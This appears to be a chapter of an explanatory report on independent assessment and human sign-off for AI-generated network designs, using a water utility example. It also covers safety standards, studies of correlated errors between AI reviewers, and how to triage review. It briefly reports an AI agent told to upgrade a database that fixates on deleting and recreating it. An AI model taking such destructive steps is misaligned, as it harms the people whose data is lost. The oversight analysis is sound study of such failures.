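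The utility can also test its reviewers directly. Someone removes one necessary part, such as the emergency procedure, from a copy of an approved design and gives the copy to reviewers who haven't seen the original. If they approve it, the utility learns that its reviewers can miss such an omission, which a signature alone would not have shown. The copy needs a clear mark so that nobody installs it.

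The procedure still depends on what the reviewers know. Three people who have spent their careers at the same plant may all regard the spare modem as normal. In Siddique's formula for independent analysis, shared blind spots limit the result no matter how many people take part. A fourth colleague from the same shift would therefore add less than someone who has worked at a different utility.

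## Obtaining an independent assessment

The utility's three reviewers helped shape the design, and the engineer who signs it rewrote much of it, so an independent assessment has to come from someone else. A good outside assessor protects the utility by bringing a fresh view of the plant and by being freer to reject the design, since they gain nothing if the project goes ahead.

Some assessors offer only one of these protections. A consultant who trained alongside the engineer is free of the manager's pressure but may overlook the same things the engineer does. Formal rules deal mainly with pressure, presumably because an organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but no similar record shows who thinks alike.

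### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, defines three degrees of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

The required degree of independence rises with the possible harm. It depends on the worst consequence of a failure for stages such as hazard analysis and operation, and on the safety integrity level (SIL) for the design of the safety system. The SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably the system must work.

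| Worst consequence | Or, for the design stage | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | SIL 1 | Another person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Another person, or another department in harder cases |
| Several deaths | SIL 3 | Another department, or another organisation in harder cases |
| Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Another organisation |

A case is harder if the organisation has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or uses new ideas or technology. A utility's first AI-generated architecture would meet at least one of these conditions.

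ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D. It doesn't require a functional safety assessment at level A. At level B it recommends one by someone other than the author. At level C the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the team. At level D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but doesn't have to come from an outside company.

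One check, the review of the hazard analysis that assigns the levels, needs the highest degree of independence at every level. A mistake there could weaken every later check. An AI-generated threat model carries the same risk. If it rates the path from the office to the pumps as minor, nobody will examine that path closely.

Neither standard covers network security, so the utility can use them only as a guide. An attacker who controls the pumps could conceivably kill several people, which suggests using an assessor from another department or organisation. A small utility has no second department that understands pump control, so its assessor has to come from outside the utility.

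### Assessing vehicles and products for security

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, lets the company decide whether a vehicle system or component needs a cybersecurity assessment. The company must base that decision on risk and give its reasons, and someone independent must review those reasons. If an assessment goes ahead, the company appoints an independent assessor and provides the information and cooperation they need. The assessor examines the plan, the treatment of risks and the effectiveness of the controls, then recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

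Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, separates the developer from the assessor more fully. The developer writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against what threats, and under what assumptions about its environment. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The scheme has seven assurance levels. The laboratory receives a description of the product's internal design from level 2 upwards and examines at least some of the source code from level 4. The certification body's supervision matters because the developer usually pays the laboratory.

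A Common Criteria certificate for the utility's gateway would cover only the version and configuration the laboratory evaluated. If the security target assumes that all traffic to the protected network passes through the gateway, the backup server's rule in flaw (a) breaks that assumption. The certificate would remain valid, but the utility could learn little from it about its own network.

### When the EU requires a third party

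The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products on the EU market. It entered into force in December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act sorts products into classes by core function, and the class determines whether manufacturers may assess their own products.

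| Class | Examples | May the manufacturer assess the product itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software and connected devices | Yes |
| Important, class I | VPN products, routers, password managers, privileged access management | Only if it fully applies recognised standards or an accepted equivalent |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | No |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | No; the Commission may also make an EU security certificate mandatory |

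Free and open-source products in the two "important" classes may use self-assessment if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.

Whether a class I product needs a third-party assessment depends largely on the standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for 41 of them, with deadlines of 30 August 2026 for the first general ones, 30 October 2026 for the product-specific ones and 30 October 2027 for the rest. A finished standard gives manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. In late 2026, a maker of class I products therefore had to check whether that had happened for its product type and, if not, plan for a third-party assessment before December 2027.

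The utility's vendor gateway could fall into class I if it mainly manages privileged access, or class II if it is mainly a firewall. But the Act covers products that someone places on the market. A utility that designs its own network from purchased parts isn't selling a product, so the Act doesn't require a third party to examine its rule table.

None of these schemes has a separate rule for AI-generated designs. They define independence in terms of people, departments and organisations, so two engineers at unconnected companies count as fully independent even if one drafts the design with a model and the other assesses it with the same model.

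### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the designer misses 20% of possible flaws and the assessor also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The usual measure of dependence is the correlation, ρ. It is 0 when one party's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same flaws. When both have the same miss rate, p, the share that both miss is:

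p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 100 possible flaws, the designer leaves 20 in the design. An independent assessor catches 16 of them and the correlated assessor catches 8, even though both have the same miss rate when tested alone.

A utility may have to choose between an assessor who misses fewer flaws and one whose errors are less correlated with the designer's. If the designer and assessor have miss rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of flaws that both miss is p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)). Suppose the designer misses 20% of flaws. An assessor who misses only 10%, but whose errors correlate with the designer's at 0.5, lets 8% of all flaws through. An assessor who misses 30% independently of the designer lets 6% through, and so is the better choice for this design despite the higher miss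 rate.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.5 in this example is realistic for leading models on at least one task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The formula gives a similar ratio. With a miss rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong 0.64% of the time, and a correlation of 0.56 raises this to 4.8%.

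Correlated judges supply less evidence than the same number of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between them. In their main test, ten judges (five smaller open-weight models, each with two prompts) had an average correlation of 0.21 and supplied as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models supplied as much as 1.4. At their level of correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 1.8. Hossain and colleagues caution that these figures describe the amount of evidence and don't predict how often a majority vote is right.

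Choosing a model from a different company made little difference. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three models from Google. Leading models shared far fewer errors with open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07. The paper's introduction says that mixing the two groups gave the most accurate majority vote, but its table shows this on only one of two datasets. On the other, the majority vote was 93.3% accurate with the three leading models alone and 91.5% accurate with the mixture.

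*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in older models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. (This percentage isn't a correlation, so it can't go into the formulas above.) More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

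They also had one model judge another's answers. The judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It overrated models from its own provider most. An AI assessor would likewise accept flaw (a) if it too regarded a central backup server as good practice.

Other kinds of diversity have also helped less than expected. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the system's judge. The two different models with the most similar errors, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, came from different families. Replacing the judge with a second stage gained 10 percentage points where their errors were least similar and only 3 where they were most similar, though the comparison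 covers just six arrangements. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors correlated even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

None of these studies tested security designs, so the utility can't look up the correlation between its drafting model and a possible assessor. It would have to measure that on designs with known flaws.

### Choosing a second model

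A second model can find errors that the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, most likely written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%.

The gain may come more from the second reviewer's ability than from its being a different model, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the stronger outside model, GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song is the only author, and one run was excluded after an audit of the records found its findings almost word for word in the script that saved them. The remaining records for the same-model reviews are unverified. Even if the figures are right,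 the best pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

Song distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer can be independent because it has not seen the conversation that produced the design, has not reviewed the design before, is not subordinate to the system that wrote it, or runs on a different model. These distinctions are also useful for questioning a vendor who offers "independent AI review", since the vendor may mean only that the same model reviews the design in a new chat window.

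The choice of reviewer can also make the result worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and had each review the other's solutions without running the code.

| Who wrote the program | Without review | After review by GPT-5.5 | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 82.8% | 91.4% |

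When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's work helped a lot, but the result was slightly worse than Claude's work alone, so a user with access to both models could have just used Claude. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than how much it differed from the writer.

The reviewer in this experiment had to return a finished program, so any mistaken criticism could damage the program. An assessor who only reports findings can't damage the design this way. The utility should have human assessors only report findings too, since anyone who rewrites part of a design can no longer assess that part independently.

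### Three tests of AI as assessor

Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and 2025 review four published assurance cases, the written arguments that a system is safe or secure. Each model rated every case from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors) on four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews. Some reviews were useful. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a claim in one case that a drug infusion pump prevented overdoses, because the case contained no evidence for it. But all four models sometimes made things up, including references to parts of the argument that didn't exist.

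The models hardly agreed on individual cases, although the average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nine of the 12 values were negative, and the highest was 0.15. The researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so the study can't show which model was right. They conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

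ThreatForest, a system from Amazon Web Services, produced much higher agreement. It reads a program's source code and generates threats, attack trees and countermeasures. In *THREATFOREST*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) evaluated the results with three AI raters that had different instructions, such as penalising anything that didn't fit the application. A fourth AI agent could confirm or lower the scores but not raise them. The raters ran on the same model as the generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

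As a check, a model from another family scored a sample without seeing the panel's ratings. One task was to decide whether an attack step matched its entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The model and the panel agreed on 12 of 14 decisions (85.7%), with a kappa of 0.70, which researchers usually call substantial. With so few decisions, one more disagreement would have cut the kappa to about 0.55. On the five-point quality scales, their scores were within one point of each other 97.6% of the time but identical only about half the time.

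Human experts can confirm or correct the panel's scores afterwards, but Leo and colleagues did not require this before reporting them. The published figures are therefore AI ratings of AI output. They acknowledge that blind spots shared by both model families could remain. The panel accepted 29% of the catalogue matches made by a separate text-matching program, but 63% of those made by Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. Claude may well be better at this task, but the panel may also have favoured answers it would have given, as Leo and colleagues note. They reply that the panel was stricter than the outside judge, but a judge can be strict in general and still lenient towards answers like its own.

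Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, so someone has to check their verdicts in another way, such as planting flaws on purpose, testing on real equipment or asking an expert to decide. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models contradict each other about the same fact, at least one must be wrong.

Muth and Margraf (2025), in *An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification*, had reference answers to check their system against. The system is meant to help certifiers apply IT-Grundschutz, the German government's catalogue of security requirements. Part of this work is matching each item in an organisation's inventory, such as a server, to the right module of the catalogue. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes a worked example for a fictional company, and the researchers compared their system's suggestions with it.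 GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ranked the right module first for 65 of 87 items. For 12 items, the right module wasn't among its first five suggestions, so a certifier choosing only from those would have had no correct option.

Muth and Margraf describe this as an early check of an unfinished system and leave the final decision to qualified experts. Their plan also raises a problem of independence, because the component that proposes security measures and the one that checks whether the organisation meets the requirements would use the same knowledge base. A false entry there could lead the first component to propose the wrong measure and the second to approve it.

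### What an AI assessor can contribute

The practical case for AI assessors is strong. Muth and Margraf report that NIS2 raises the number of regulated organisations in Germany from about 4,500 to 29,500, while qualified certifiers are scarce. Human certifiers get tired and usually examine only a sample of a large design, whereas ThreatForest's panel scored all 3,551 items in its study. AI assessment is also cheap. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's review added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per program. A utility could afford an AI assessment after every change to its firewall, while a consultant might come once a year.

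A model can apply the same criteria to every rule, but it can also make the same mistake each time, so consistency is a weaker argument for using one than it sounds. Models may also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they tend to criticise correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. An engineer who has dismissed 40 false alarms may dismiss the next finding too, even if it is real.

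An assessment company can lose its accreditation or face a negligence claim, and its insurer will want to know how it works. An AI system's approval comes with none of these safeguards, and the system can't compensate anyone.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewing another AI's output tends to repeat its errors unless the reviewer has an outside specification to check against. It cites a case in which a second AI agent accepted the first one's faulty chip designs. It also cites an industrial trial in which human-written specifications made developers 90.9% more likely to adopt an AI reviewer's suggestions, although developers can adopt bad suggestions. The utility already has an outside specification in the list of threats its reviewers wrote before they saw the draft. An AI assessor with that list could find that the original draft doesn't address the night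 operator's entry, even if the assessor would never have thought of a gateway failure itself.

It makes sense to use AI assessors to add findings but never to clear a design. An engineer can check a reported problem against the rule table or a manual, and ruling out a false one takes perhaps an hour. If the assessor reports no problems, the design might be sound or both models might overlook the same kind of problem, and the utility can't tell which.

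The utility can get a rough idea of whether the assessing model shares the drafting model's blind spots by giving it the original draft, which has three known flaws, without hinting at what is wrong. If the assessing model also misses the lack of emergency access, the utility has found a shared blind spot. Three flaws are far too few to calculate a correlation, but they may be enough to rule out a poor assessor.

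### An assessment for the water utility

The utility now has version 3 of the design, which the engineer is prepared to sign. The general manager could commission an assessment on these terms:

| Term | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Assessor | An engineer with experience of both pump control and network security, from another utility or a consultancy |
| Excluded | Anyone who worked on the design, and anyone from the gateway's vendor, the integrator or a company that earns money from either |
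| Appointment | The general manager appoints the assessor and pays a fixed fee, whatever the result |
| Materials | The design, access requirements, threat lists, equipment inventory, rule table, assurance case, test results and provenance record |
| Access | Two days at the plant, including part of a night shift, and permission to question any employee or supplier |
| Method | The assessor writes their own list of threats before opening the design |
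| AI tools | Allowed for extra findings, but the assessor names each model, avoids the one that drafted the design and verifies every finding personally |
| Result | Acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection, with reasons |
| Power | A rejection stops installation; only the general manager may override it, in writing and with reasons |

The assessor can check the provenance record to see which model to avoid. If the record names only a public chatbot, the assessor should avoid all models from the company that makes it, although the studies of shared errors suggest that this gives limited protection. The assessor's own threat list matters more because they write it before any model has influenced them. Any AI tool the assessor uses should also run where the utility's network details stay private.

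Small utilities could keep the cost down by assessing each other's designs. If two utilities swap designs, they may go easy on each other because each is also being assessed by the other. With three, the first can assess the second's design, the second the third's, and the third the first's, so that no utility assesses its own assessor.

The general manager can override a rejection by the assessor because someone has to weigh it against the risk of leaving the pumps without remote maintenance. The engineer who signs doesn't have that power, since the assessment is partly a check on the engineer. If the utility is in the EU, its management body should see the assessor's report before it approves the design.

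Suppose the assessor visits the plant and asks to see the two control-room machines that are allowed to connect to the pump controllers. One of them accepts remote logins from the office network. An IT technician enabled this two years ago so that he could install updates remotely. The firewall rules are correct and the solver's proof is valid, but neither covers the route from the office network through this machine to the pumps. The setting isn't in the inventory, the design or anything else an AI assessor would have received. The assessor rejects version 3. The engineer disables the remote login and adds a check for it to the installation tests, and the assessor then tries to log in from the technician's desk.

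## Deciding what may be deployed without individual sign-off

The water utility's reviewers spent several days on one design, and an outside assessor spent two. That is reasonable for a network through which an attacker could reach the pumps, but an organisation whose AI systems draft dozens of designs a week can't give each one that much time. Where the law doesn't already require a person's decision, the organisation has to choose which designs a named person must sign and how to catch errors in the others.

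### Four positions on who should approve what

US engineering boards come closest to requiring a person to sign every design. A licensed engineer is responsible for each document that needs a seal, whatever software drafted it, and federal agencies need an authorizing official's decision for each system. The best argument for requiring a signature on every design is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which designs are harmless. An organisation that exempted "routine" firewall changes would probably have exempted the backup server's rule in flaw (a). The drawback is that every design has to wait for the same few people.

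Others would make sign-off depend on how much harm a design could do. IEC 61508 already calls for a more independent assessor as the possible harm rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) advises software companies to decide in advance which code changes may skip human review. Skilled engineers have limited time, and skipping review of a design for an office printer would leave them more of it for the pumps. But if someone mistakenly exempts a dangerous design from sign-off, no qualified person will look at it.

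People can also approve rules instead of designs. Automated checks then admit any design that follows the rules, and a person sees only the exceptions. Microsoft works partly this way when it tests Azure's firewall changes against its contracts. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes a Google Cloud executive who describes a similar move in cyber defence, from people approving actions to people overseeing AI systems. A person can read one rule carefully, and software will apply it equally strictly to every design. But the software checks only the written rules, so a design could pass without emergency access if no rule requires it.

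Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that human approval adds less than its supporters claim. "Humans are not terribly consistent," he says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. In Hembree's fuller account, Brandwine compares reviewers to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do it well at first but soon get worse. Brandwine would reserve human approval for cases that need it. For the rest, Amazon relies on narrow permissions, automatic limits and logs that show which agent acted and for whom. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes.

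Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells AI agents and human approvals slow them down. Brandwine is also describing a stream of small, similar decisions. An engineer who spends two days on one network is less likely to stop paying attention. The main danger in that case is that the draft narrows the engineer's search, and changing the order of review can reduce that danger.

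*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles for people beyond correcting errors, including resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. A signature may be worth having simply because it makes someone answerable, but in that case the utility shouldn't count it as a technical check.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, and by the end the company was labelling about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

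The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
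| Merged into the company's code | 91% | 85% |

If the 89% review rate also held in early 2025, the number of changes without human review had risen about ninefold by April 2026. In early 2025, 11 of every 100 changes would have had no human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 changes for every 100 it had produced in early 2025, and the review rate had fallen to 68%, so about 99 of them had no human review.

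He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", but the share of changes that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. That doesn't show that quality fell, because reviewers may have rejected more bad changes. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after approval. Their share of all changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers accounted for the developers' usual habits.

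These results count against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people review less, but they don't show that the missing reviews were worthless. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that a rising total lowers the share of reverts. A firewall rule that opened a path from the office to the pumps might never be reverted, because everything would work normally until an attacker used it.

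The company kept pace with the higher volume of changes by letting more of them skip human review. Careful review did not get faster. Among changes that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the volume rose. This is a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so others may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

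Studies of other projects disagree about whether people neglect AI-written changes in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 332 active code repositories, where people reviewed AI changes 3 to 12 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap was no longer consistent when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. He et al. found no gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month.

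*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes people made with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, perhaps because they chose easy tasks. A company that wants outsiders' work to receive more scrutiny evidently can't rely on reviewers to provide it unprompted.

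AI-written changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found that AI-written changes went through no extra rounds but took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

According to a March 2026 Financial Times report, relayed in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

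Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that the later version no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes as a factor. It is unclear from the public record whether the requirements ever existed.

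The reported rule would be reasonable as a temporary measure. A company that doesn't yet know which AI-assisted changes are dangerous can send them all to experienced people while it finds out. If the rule were permanent, it would give senior engineers the stream of repeated approvals that Brandwine warns about.

The rule would also sort changes by the tool that helped write them, which poorly predicts the harm they can do. An engineer who copied the same bad advice from the wiki by hand would have caused the same outage, and a senior engineer who trusted the wiki might have approved the change. In October 2026, Amazon revised its guideline for the role of software engineer. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, treats the outcome as most important, whichever tools an engineer uses.

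### How well human approval works now

The case for keeping human approval depends partly on how well it works today. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" in a speech in San Francisco on 24 March 2026, and described the chance to disrupt it as a huge opportunity. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports NCSC research showing that the number of defects per line of code has barely changed, while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average, so the total number of defects doubles about as fast.

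In a blog post on the same day, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, wrote that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists the safeguards he proposes, including deterministic guardrails and AI review of all code, whoever wrote it. Deterministic guardrails are fixed rules that limit what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over. Chismon imagines a future in which such limits could make AI-written code more tightly restricted than today's best software services.

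Both views can be right, because the risk depends on safeguards that many organisations don't have yet. The NCSC also admits in its blog post, quoted in The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, that nobody knows exactly which safeguards will be needed. The NCSC's advice is about code, but a fixed limit also works for a network if somebody can state it precisely, such as "no office machine may connect to a pump controller".

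*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the human approvals that US federal agencies already require, mainly in the military. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff, and often lacks deep knowledge of each one. Officials therefore tend to treat complete, familiar-looking documents as a sign of a careful project, and they more readily approve a package that "looks right", regardless of how secure the system is.

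Assessments range from a phone call to a physical inspection. Some assessors routinely ask for physical hardware documents for systems that run in the cloud. Few people understand all of the software, the threats, the mission and the official process. Without that knowledge, an assessment becomes what Carroll calls "compliance theater", a completed checklist that identifies no real risks. AI is likely to make this worse, because a language model can produce a complete package in the expected format as easily for a bad design as for a good one.

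Carroll recommends that officials publish a short list of critical controls that a system must meet before authorization. AI red teams, which are automated systems that imitate enemy attacks on a network, would then test the system continuously, and officials would stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist. She still wants experts to validate the AI systems' findings. She also wants a "no list" of high-risk systems, such as nuclear submarines, that can't be accepted automatically across the military based on one authorization. She rejects an earlier proposal to skip all compliance work before authorization, because a financial penalty can't undo the exposure of sensitive data.

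She found no baseline figures for how long authorizations take, so she relied on qualitative evidence from documents, practitioners' accounts and an invented drone project. The brief gives good reasons to doubt some human assessments, but it doesn't measure how often they fail or test whether AI red teams do better. An automated attack on working pumps could also cause an accident, so the utility would have to test a copy of its network.

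### Forty designs and forty hours

Suppose a regional company runs several waterworks and its AI systems produce 40 designs a week. A full review takes three hours, so reviewing every design would take 120 hours a week, but the company's qualified reviewers have only 40 hours between them.

If the company requires a full review of every design, the reviewers finish 13 a week and the queue grows by 27. After ten weeks, 270 designs are waiting, which is about 20 weeks of work. Some of them will be repairs for known weaknesses, so the delay also creates risks. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems while critical fixes were waiting for authorization.

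The company could instead review every design for one hour, or review 13 designs for three hours each. The better choice depends on how much a reviewer can find in an hour and how well the company picks the 13. Suppose a full review catches 80% of serious flaws, and the 13 riskiest designs account for 75% of the harm that flaws in all 40 could cause.

| Policy | Calculation | Share of possible harm prevented |
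|---|---|---|
| One hour for all 40, if an hour catches 15% of flaws | 100% × 15% | 15% |
| One hour for all 40, if an hour catches 40% of flaws | 100% × 40% | 40% |
| Three hours for 13 designs picked at random | 13/40 × 80% | 26% |
| Three hours for the 13 riskiest designs | 75% × 80% | 60% |

With these numbers, a one-hour review of every design is better than full review of the riskiest third only if one hour catches more than 60% of flaws. That is plausible for a short form with a few settings, but a reviewer of a network architecture could spend most of the first hour finding out what the machines do. The advantage of full review depends on sorting the designs well by risk, because full review of a random third is worse than a moderately good one-hour review of every design.

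A company's reviews can also become less thorough without the company choosing this. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes the typical reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled, while the number they commented on stayed at about three a month.

Designs that get no human review still need automated checks, and the company needs to find out whether it is sorting designs correctly. Each week, it could fully review the 12 riskiest designs, which takes 36 hours, and one picked at random from the other 28, which takes three. It could spend the remaining hour on designs that fail an automated check.

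Over a year, the reviewers would examine 52 of the 1,456 designs in the lower-risk group. If they found no serious flaws, the true rate of serious flaws in the group could still be as high as 5.6% at the 95% confidence level, or about 80 designs. Reviewing the sample can reveal that the sorting went badly wrong, but it can't establish that the group is safe, so the company should include only designs whose failure it could tolerate.

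### Five criteria for sorting designs

Consequence, reversibility, exposure, novelty and checkability together are a workable basis for deciding which designs need individual sign-off. The table applies these criteria to the utility's remote access design and to an AI-generated rule that lets five office computers use a new printer.

| Criterion | Question | Remote access to the pumps | Office printer |
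|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | What could happen if the design is wrong? | An attacker runs the pumps and people lose safe water | Someone reads or delays print jobs |
| Reversibility | Can staff undo the harm? | They can delete a rule but not undo an illness | Yes, by deleting the rule |
| Exposure | Who can reach the system? | Outside vendors, and anyone who steals a vendor's login | Five named office computers |
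| Novelty | Has the organisation used this design before? | No | Yes, for 30 other printers |
| Checkability | Can software check everything that matters? | No, since emergency access depends on people | Yes: the sources, the destination, the port, and that the printer can't open connections |
| Decision | Who approves it? | A named signer, after an independent assessment | Software, under a rule that a person has signed |

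The organisation shouldn't add these answers up into a score, because four reassuring answers could then outweigh a threat to the water supply. A design that could cause serious or irreversible harm should always have an individual sign-off, even when software can check every property on the list, because a person still has to judge whether the list is complete.

Any other design can be deployed automatically if it is familiar, software can check it fully, and outsiders can't reach it. If it fails one of these conditions, it gets a short human review. A public web form for reporting leaks might fall into this second group, since anyone can reach it but its failure would do limited harm.

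Reversibility needs a separate question because a mistake with modest consequences can still be permanent. Brandwine describes an agent that is told to upgrade a database and fixates on deleting and recreating it. Staff can restore a deleted firewall rule in a minute but may never recover deleted records.

The backup server's rule is a good test of any sorting method, because software that sorted by description could easily group a request labelled "nightly backups" with a routine request for a printer. The company's software should instead sort changes by what they can reach, and send every rule that involves a pump controller to a person, regardless of its label. The AI system that drafted a design shouldn't decide which group the design belongs to.

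People will also learn to describe their designs in whatever way gets approved fastest. Carroll reports a federal version of this called "authorizing official shopping", in which project teams search for an official willing to take them on and have an incentive to pick one who seems to demand less.

Two small changes that look harmless separately can also combine to open a route like the one through the control-room machine. The checks should therefore cover the whole network as it would be after the change, and an engineer should look over the accumulated changes every few months.

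The IT manager still signs the printer rule. The manager reads the template, decides which requests it may admit, and answers for every printer that software adds under it. This is a much better use of the manager's attention than 30 separate approvals, and it addresses Brandwine's objection while keeping a named person responsible.

### When an approval stops being valid

A signature covers one version of a design, under the conditions that the signer knew about. Four kinds of event can end its validity.

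The design may change after sign-off. Carroll notes that federal teams must document significant changes and may have to resubmit them, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. The manager of her invented drone project must either install updates and ask for forgiveness later or leave operators without fixes for months. The utility can avoid this problem by listing in the sign-off record which changes need a new signature.

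An assumption may turn out to be false even if nobody has altered the design. The remote login that the assessor found on a control-room machine undermined version 3 in this way. Amazon's outdated wiki caused a similar problem. The record should therefore list the most important assumptions, who will recheck them, and how often.

A new threat can raise the residual risk above the level the general manager accepted, even if the design and the site haven't changed. If researchers publish a way to get past the gateway's login, for example, both the engineer and the general manager have to make a new decision.

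An employee might ask an AI system to tidy up the approved document, or run the original prompt on a newer model. The new version can look almost identical but contain a different firewall rule. The approval should therefore apply to one exact file, which the utility can identify by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. SecGuru can compare the two rule tables but not the text, so a person has to check that no step is missing from the new version's emergency procedure.

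A fixed expiry date stays the same when any of these events occurs. Katie Arrington, a former acting chief information officer of the US Department of Defense, makes this complaint about federal authorizations in a passage that Carroll quotes. She compares an authorization to a snapshot of software that changes with every patch.

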